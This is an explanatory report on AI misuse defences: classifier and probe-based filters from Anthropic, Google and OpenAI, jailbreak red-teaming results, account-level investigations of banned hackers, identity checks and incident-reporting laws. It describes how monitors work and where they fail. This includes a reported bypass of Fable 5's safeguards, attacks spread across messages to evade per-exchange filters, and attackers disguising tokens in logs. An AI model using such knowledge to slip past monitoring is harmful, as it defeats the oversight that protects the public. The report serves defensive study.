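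The software that enforces the permissions can fail too. Google reports that an attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM to turn restricted keys into administrator credentials. But LiteLLM's security notice describes the flaw as normally requiring administrator access to exploit, so it is unclear how the attacker was able to use it.

**Isolated test environments** could have stopped the malware in the fake job test from reaching Binance's network. Segal recommends running such code on a temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards. But an engineer who is secretly job hunting is unlikely to ask his employer for one, and may hesitate to report a problem. Segal therefore urges companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who come forward. GTG-50020's first victim had an isolated environment, but it failed because the vendor had put real keys inside it. Developers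 face a similar problem with tampered packages. They can test a new version on a machine without credentials, but the systems that build and publish the finished software usually need some.

**Logs of agent actions** cannot prevent a theft, but they can help defenders stop it sooner. A record of the sandbox's output would have shown it releasing keys. Gateway records are the most useful for detecting stolen keys, because the first sign of trouble may be the tiny requests thieves send to check whether a key works. A log of Claude's own actions could have missed MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's malware, because the settings file, not Claude, started the download. The group also named its access tokens after Microsoft Copilot so that they would look like part of a normal AI tool in the records. At Binance, a complete log of the AI tool's actions on 20 October would show whether the attackers had deceived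 it, broken it or given it direct instructions.

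## Filters that check each exchange: Constitutional Classifiers

A thief with a stolen API key still has to send every request through the company that runs the model. That company can check each exchange for forbidden content and refuse to answer or cut the answer short. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one of the best documented systems for doing this. A classifier is a model that labels text as permitted or forbidden, and Anthropic built these to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They look for harmful subjects, unlike the filter that EchoLeak got past, which looks for planted instructions.

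### How written rules become a filter

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The rules for chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is meant to keep the classifier from blocking harmless chemistry.

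A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category in the rules. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier is trained on the same content in many forms. The researchers add harmless text from contractors and fine-tune a language model on the labelled collection. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain, without waiting for real people to ask about the subject. The training set needs protection against the kind of poisoning that Bowers and colleagues tested.

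The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's message before Claude answered. The other monitored the answer as Claude wrote it and estimated, at every token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer. Users could therefore read an answer as it appeared, without waiting for the finished text to be checked. But the software couldn't take back words already on the screen, so the classifier had to recognise a harmful answer early.

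### The tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their best-known results come from different ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer nearly all questions on a forbidden subject. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Usage logs suggest that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but none of their 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. By a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the most successful tester got six answers across all of that person's reports.

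However, this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The researchers built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons and had a much longer list of permitted subjects. They tested it with automated jailbreak attempts, including kinds that were not in the training data. Anthropic reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

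The 3,000 hours of human testing therefore provide little evidence about the version with few refusals. Anthropic has since reported that a bug bounty on the first-generation system produced one universal jailbreak.

### Probes that screen all traffic

The first system judged questions and answers separately, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that judges the answer together with the question. Testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

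To reduce the computing required, the researchers put a check that uses little computing before the more demanding one. The first check screens every exchange and passes on only those that look suspicious. It can be oversensitive because flagging a harmless exchange by mistake uses only a little extra computing, and the user notices nothing.

In the final design the cheap check is a probe. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, which are lists of numbers that the software normally uses once and discards. The probe computes a score for each token *t* from these numbers:

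*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations from all layers, and *w* and *b* are numbers the probe learned in training. A higher score means the exchange looks more harmful. The researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens during training, because otherwise one odd word could get the exchange flagged.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. A simple training method would push the probe to give those sentences intermediate scores. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. This let the probe rate a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty, while heavily penalizing a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

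A probe takes very little compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the two together let fewer through than either did alone.

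The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is a method that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
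| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final design needs much less extra computing, about 1% by Anthropic's estimate, down from 23.7%. The evidence that it is also the hardest to break is weaker. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. But experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe.

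The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the system monitored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the first-generation design. Both intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

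### Why an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms

Because harmful exchanges are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The filter would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

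In general, if *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

At these error rates, about one exchange in a thousand would have to be harmful for half the alarms to be real, which is roughly 100 times the share in the example.

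If a second check keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half the alarms are real. But the system then misses about ten harmful exchanges instead of five.

The calculation assumes that the second check corrects the first one's mistakes. A second classifier with the same training might wrongly flag the same harmless chemistry question, and would then clear far fewer than 99% of the false alarms. This is another reason to combine a probe with a classifier that reads the text.

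Anthropic's system has a much more sensitive first stage than the one in the example. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, or 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges, and the system flags 0.05%, or 5,000. The second stage therefore clears about 99% of what it receives. If only 100 exchanges were harmful, nearly all of the 5,000 flags would still be mistakes. That may be acceptable when a mistake blocks one answer, but a company that banned a customer after every flag would lose thousands of honest customers, so it needs to review the whole account before banning anyone.

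The ten missed exchanges may also do less harm than one might expect, because making a weapon takes many steps and a beginner would need correct help with most of them. If each forbidden question had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance of five in a row getting through would be one in 100,000. But an attacker can retry, and with a universal jailbreak the chances are not independent, because a method that works on one question will probably work on the next. This is why Anthropic pays testers to look for universal jailbreaks in particular.

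### Google's probes for hacking requests

Google also uses probes to monitor Gemini for requests for help with hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a request through if the probe's score is low, treats it as an attack if the score is high, and has a full language model read it only if the score falls in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the system cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, although the margins of error overlap.

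Long prompts were the hardest to check. Programmers sometimes paste in whole codebases, and a probe that averages its score over hundreds of thousands of tokens can miss a single harmful request. Such a probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The researchers' preferred probe, which averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, missed 3%.

The results below compare that probe with Flash, each working alone.

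| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both appear far less accurate than Anthropic's weapons filter, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Kramár and colleagues found that harmful requests in this field closely resemble defensive work and ordinary programming.

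The researchers chose their thresholds by treating a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The base rates explain this choice, since ordinary requests are far more common than security questions. If one in a hundred of 10 million requests were legitimate security work, the probe alone would wrongly flag about 6,700 security requests and about 69,000 ordinary ones. But any given request from a security professional would still be nearly ten times as likely to be flagged as one from another programmer.

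The researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. They also studied only users' messages. A monitor that also checks the model's answers, as Anthropic's does, might catch some of the attacks theirs missed.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's filter for biology also has two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier checks whether the content is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then checks it for harm. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of misuse instead of topic. A topic check is probably easier to build, but it sends all harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

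When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it added classifiers for hacking that read the model's activations, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The document gives no error rates for them. OpenAI does report that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak tests leave out the production classifiers, so the results do not show how much the filters add. OpenAI also warns that its extra checks may interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

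### How much harmless work to block

Lowering the threshold of any such filter makes it miss less harm but refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds low enough to block some requests it considers probably harmless, and it calls this range of requests the safety margin.

The margin was especially wide for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with classifiers for hacking, distillation, and most of biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told, which is less annoying than a refusal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes requests that were flagged correctly, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions the filters disrupted by mistake. It is also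 an average, and a biologist would have triggered the filters far more often than a novelist. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws, so the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

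A company can reduce false alarms without missing more harm by training the classifier to better distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People could then get help with laboratory results or school biology, but the filter still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

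Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks cannot confirm this, because blocks would also fall if Anthropic had only raised the threshold for blocking. To check the claim, outsiders would need to see the share of harmful requests the safeguards missed before and after the change.

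### Narrow subjects and ordinary-looking requests

Filters of this kind work best when few people have a legitimate reason to request the material and the danger is visible in the text. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, and rules can describe them fairly precisely. Hardly any other users will ask about anything related, so the filter can be strict and still refuse only a tiny share of traffic.

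In biology as a whole, however, beneficial work can involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it extended the filter to most of biology because it was no longer sure that blocking the narrow set was enough, and this caused the false alarms.

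In cybersecurity, the same request can be criminal or legitimate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk and low-risk activities that serve both attackers and defenders, and harmless uses such as fixing known flaws. Breaking into a network during an authorised test belongs in the high-risk group, and it differs from an attack in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier that reads only the exchange can't check this, and users can lie about it, as the operators behind GTG-1002 did. Anthropic therefore blocks most high-risk requests in Fable and lets organisations apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. For these organisations, the decision to allow a request depends partly on an identity check.

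Splitting up the work, as GTG-1002 did, makes each exchange even less informative. Google found the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its probe missed three times as many attacks when the harmful intent emerged over several messages.

Propaganda is even harder to filter, because the text may contain nothing forbidden. The operators behind Bogus Bylines asked for the same help with articles and pitches that freelance writers do, so a filter strict enough to stop the operators would also stop the freelancers. Fraud raises a similar problem. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover scams or most social engineering, although separate classifiers cover some of the excluded activities. A filter that judges each exchange separately also can't detect patterns across many exchanges that can reveal an operation, such as the Bangladeshi operator's rotation between accounts.

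## Finding the people behind misuse: 832 banned accounts

To catch someone whose individual requests look harmless, a developer has to examine the whole account, and often several accounts together. In June 2026, Anthropic published what it had learned from doing this with hackers in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

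### How the study classified the accounts

Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The team summarized each user's activity and matched the techniques in each summary to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as getting in, avoiding detection or taking data. If a user had Claude write a program that steals passwords and then disguise it from security software, the team could record one technique for the theft and another for the disguise. The team recorded 13,873 such observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

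The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, called ARiES. It adds up the threat the user poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. Formulas for security risk usually multiply such factors, so any zero makes the total zero. Someone who got Claude to write working malware but had no known victim would then score zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to notice such people early, so they chose addition. As a result, the score ranks how worrying a case is but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

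### Malware, lateral movement and orchestration

Most of these users had Claude help them prepare an attack, and few had it work inside a victim's systems. Writing malware was the most common use, found in 560 of the accounts (67%). About 65% of the users had Claude help disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

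Those 54 accounts averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other technique was as strong a sign of a high-risk user. Some of that gap may come from how the score is calculated, since Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight.

Technical skill predicted risk poorly. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a user tried was no better a predictor. The median account used 16. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, used 30 and got the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

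Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to orchestration, meaning the way its framework linked these techniques into a largely automatic attack. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so a user who asks for 30 scripts over six months could look identical to a group whose agents use the same 30 techniques in an afternoon. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK. The argument that orchestration is the main sign of danger rests heavily on this one group, although the agent-run campaigns that Anthropic reported in September fit it.

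The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users also asked for more help with work inside networks, such as listing a victim's user accounts, and less help with phishing. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) suggests that attackers have moved on from phishing to more useful activities. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

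### Why banned accounts cannot measure all misuse

Suppose 1,000 people use a model to write malware and another 1,000 use it to write phishing emails. If the company catches 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, malware writers will make up 86% of the banned accounts, although they were only half of the offenders. The 832 banned accounts may well be skewed in a similar way, because a phishing email can look like an ordinary business email, while malware usually looks more suspicious. If the company improves its detection of lateral movement, its figures will show a rise in lateral movement even if attackers have changed nothing.

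The sample also left out some of the hackers Anthropic banned, because the team chose accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. The study uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but one person can have many accounts, and the Bangladeshi propagandist had 29.

The 832 accounts are therefore good evidence of what detected users asked Claude to do, but weak evidence for the study's claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Mishcon de Reya thinks the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing, since they have the most reason to avoid a monitored service.

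### From a first flag to a ban

Many investigations begin when a classifier flags an exchange. The software can respond immediately by adding instructions to Claude's system prompt or stopping the answer, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). But one flag is weak evidence against a person, and an active account can contain far more text than anyone has time to read.

In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic condenses records of model use. A model first summarizes what the user wanted and what happened in each exchange, reducing what may be hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one account, and writes a report with a harm rating and references to typical exchanges. A single request to click a button on a website could come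 from someone testing the site, but an account report can reveal thousands of such requests, which may come from a click farm that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

If the report looks worrying, a reviewer reads the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample helps because a model that has misjudged an account might cite only exchanges that support its mistake. When the company's staff checked summaries of single exchanges, they rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm. At that rate, a report based on 300 summaries would draw on about 12 that fall short of that standard. Sumers and colleagues found the account reports highly reliable but gave no comparable figure.

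Another tool, Clio, looks for patterns across many users. It records features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and groups similar conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each group so that analysts can browse them. *Clio* (2024) describes one group in which many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also found accounts reselling access to Claude, and a set of accounts that all used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play.

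Clio can also help check the classifiers. It showed that they were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing how much damage a monster could do. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Anthropic calls Clio privacy-preserving. In general research, Clio removes personal details and discards small groups, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) found that private information could still leak. In safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a small number of staff may see those results. The people under investigation therefore get much less privacy than the tool's description suggests, which is hard to avoid when the aim is to find them.

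Clio relies on patterns, so it is of little use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To find such cases, investigators look for sudden changes in an account's activity, compare their records with other companies' reports, and watch social media and hacker forums.

Anthropic doesn't ban anyone on the basis of a Clio group alone. It may warn the user or close the account, and banned users can appeal. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, equal to roughly 3% of the number of appeals, counting bans for all reasons. The low rate could mean that few bans were mistaken, or that the reviewers, who work for the company that imposed the bans, seldom overturn its decisions.

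### Attribution, indicators and return

Investigators can ban an account without knowing who owns it, but they need some idea of who is responsible to judge what the attacker wants and who else may be at risk. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it, because one person with AI agents can now do work that once took a skilled team.

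Attackers still make mistakes. A ShinyHunters affiliate who collected stolen credentials on a large scale also exposed the address of one of his servers and the tokens that controlled his Telegram bots. Investigators can use details like these to connect accounts that otherwise seem unrelated.

They can also become indicators that other organisations search for in their records. Anthropic's September report includes attackers' internet addresses, Telegram group numbers and places where they sent stolen data. Addresses go out of date quickly because an attacker can rent another server, but descriptions of methods usually stay useful longer. The company says it gives indicators, descriptions of methods and findings to governments and industry partners, and contacts victims in some cases. How much each receives is not public.

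A determined user can often get around a ban for little more than the price of a new account. GTG-50020, the group that stole an AI vendor's keys, ran an automated system that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks and stored them for later. The system also sent victims to copies of real verification pages. When the victims completed a genuine check, the group took over their verified sessions and documents. Anthropic doesn't report that the group used this system to open Claude accounts, but the same methods could work against an AI company.

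### What investigators cannot see

Account monitoring cannot detect people who run open-weight models privately, and those models may be nearly as capable as Claude. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that open-weight models as capable as Claude Mythos 5, such as GLM 5.3, are already freely available. This is one security blogger's opinion, but an attacker needs only a model capable enough to carry out the attack.

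Other attackers divide their work among models from different providers, so each provider has only part of the evidence. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that attackers may use different AI models for different steps. The activist who attacked European political parties with stolen keys had agents check findings from several models.

Until recently, many business customers had also arranged for Anthropic to keep no record of their prompts or the model's answers. Without those records, a classifier can check each exchange as it happens, but nobody can compare it with later ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a jailbreak in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Someone with a record of all of them would easily recognise the attack.

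In June 2026 Anthropic therefore began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be stored for 30 days. It promised that staff could read a conversation only in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log would record every access. Banks and other regulated companies objected that they could not send sensitive information on those terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by September the company was backing away from the requirement. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, its own system for monitoring without storage.

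Under the new arrangement, customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyses the records there, without any Anthropic employee reviewing them, and sends any warnings to the customer, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. This should work well against a thief using a bank's stolen key, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the offender. It is also unclear how investigators would connect an attack spread over several customers' keys if each customer received only its own warnings.

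### Identity checks

Anthropic introduced identity checks for some Claude users in April 2026. These users show a passport or other government-issued photo ID to Persona, an outside company, and may have to take a selfie. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) reported that no other major chatbot had such checks at the time, and that they might damage Anthropic's reputation for privacy.

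Such checks create a store of identity documents and face data that could leak, and people can't change their faces as they would a password. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Persona had already been criticized for how long it keeps data and for having Peter Thiel as an investor. A government critic may also have good reason not to link a passport to an account full of private questions.

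Anthropic replied that the updated policy concerned a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and that the check gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* adds that Persona holds the images, Anthropic doesn't copy them or train models on them, and contracts restrict how Persona may use them. These protections are reasonable, but users have to take them on trust. Anthropic can still view the records through Persona's system and may have to hand over data in response to a valid legal demand.

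An ID check makes it more expensive to open accounts in bulk, but it does not show what a person intends to do. The person who passed the check may also not be the one using the account, as GTG-50020's fake verification pages illustrate.

### Trusted-access programmes

For security work, Anthropic and OpenAI now combine identity checks with evidence about the applicant's job. Approved users get help with tasks that the filters block for everyone else. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels since October.

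| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids or interbank transfers | Organisations, with the US government involved in the review | 25 | None |

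Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. Participants generally have to let Anthropic store their data, though some organisations are exempt.

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so both companies require extra protection. Anthropic makes organisations replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys at the lowest level as well. OpenAI requires individuals in its Daybreak programme to log in with a physical security key.

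These rules favour established organisations. Independent researchers can't get beyond Anthropic's lowest level, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client. OpenAI's programme is not available in every region, and its support staff cannot explain or overturn a failed check. OpenAI also removed some users' access after its own technical error, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

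No single developer knows all the software that hospitals, power companies and telephone networks depend on, as Aspen Digital points out, so companies that decide privately who gets early access can leave whole sectors unprotected. Applicants who are refused without a reason may suspect that connections mattered more than risk.

Anthropic replies, in part, that most people don't need the programme because ordinary models can review code and help fix known flaws. Mishcon de Reya disputes this for Claude Fable, whose safeguards interrupted routine security work in the firm's own tests. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, and those who ask for a higher level can get a lower one in the meantime. OpenAI argues that safeguards should get stronger as models become more capable, while legitimate defenders get quicker access. It has promised to keep expanding its programme.

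The companies can't easily avoid choosing who can use tools capable of breaking into a power grid. But they could explain their refusals and let someone independent hear appeals without making the tools available to everyone.

### What the law requires developers to report

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

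| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | The state, with a new office in its financial regulator overseeing developers | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

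These duties cover much less than companies choose to publish. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an incident counts in California if tampering with a model causes serious harm, a developer loses control of a model and someone gets hurt, a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards, or a catastrophic risk becomes real. An analysis by the California State Assembly puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

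GTG-1002's break-ins and most of what the 832 banned accounts did would probably not have qualified. The Binance theft was well above $1 billion, but the law applies to the developers of advanced models, and Binance has not said which model its AI tool used. The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a large surveillance operation might qualify.

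New York's attorney general will be able to sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The regulator may also consider additional reporting requirements, so the state could later require reports on more than the worst incidents.

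### Whether outsiders can check

The public will see little of what developers report, because California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The state may share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries without names, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Secrecy protects victims and can keep attackers from learning how investigators found them, but it also leaves outside researchers dependent on the companies' own accounts.

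Published indicators let outsiders check parts of those accounts, as in the GTG-20006 case. Anthropic also offers an interactive version of its ATT&CK results, but outsiders can't tell whether the team classified a user correctly or gave a fair risk score without seeing the original conversations.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. To assess account monitoring, an auditor would need random samples of both banned and unbanned accounts. The banned accounts would show how often the company bans innocent users, and the unbanned accounts would give a first estimate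 of how much misuse it misses.
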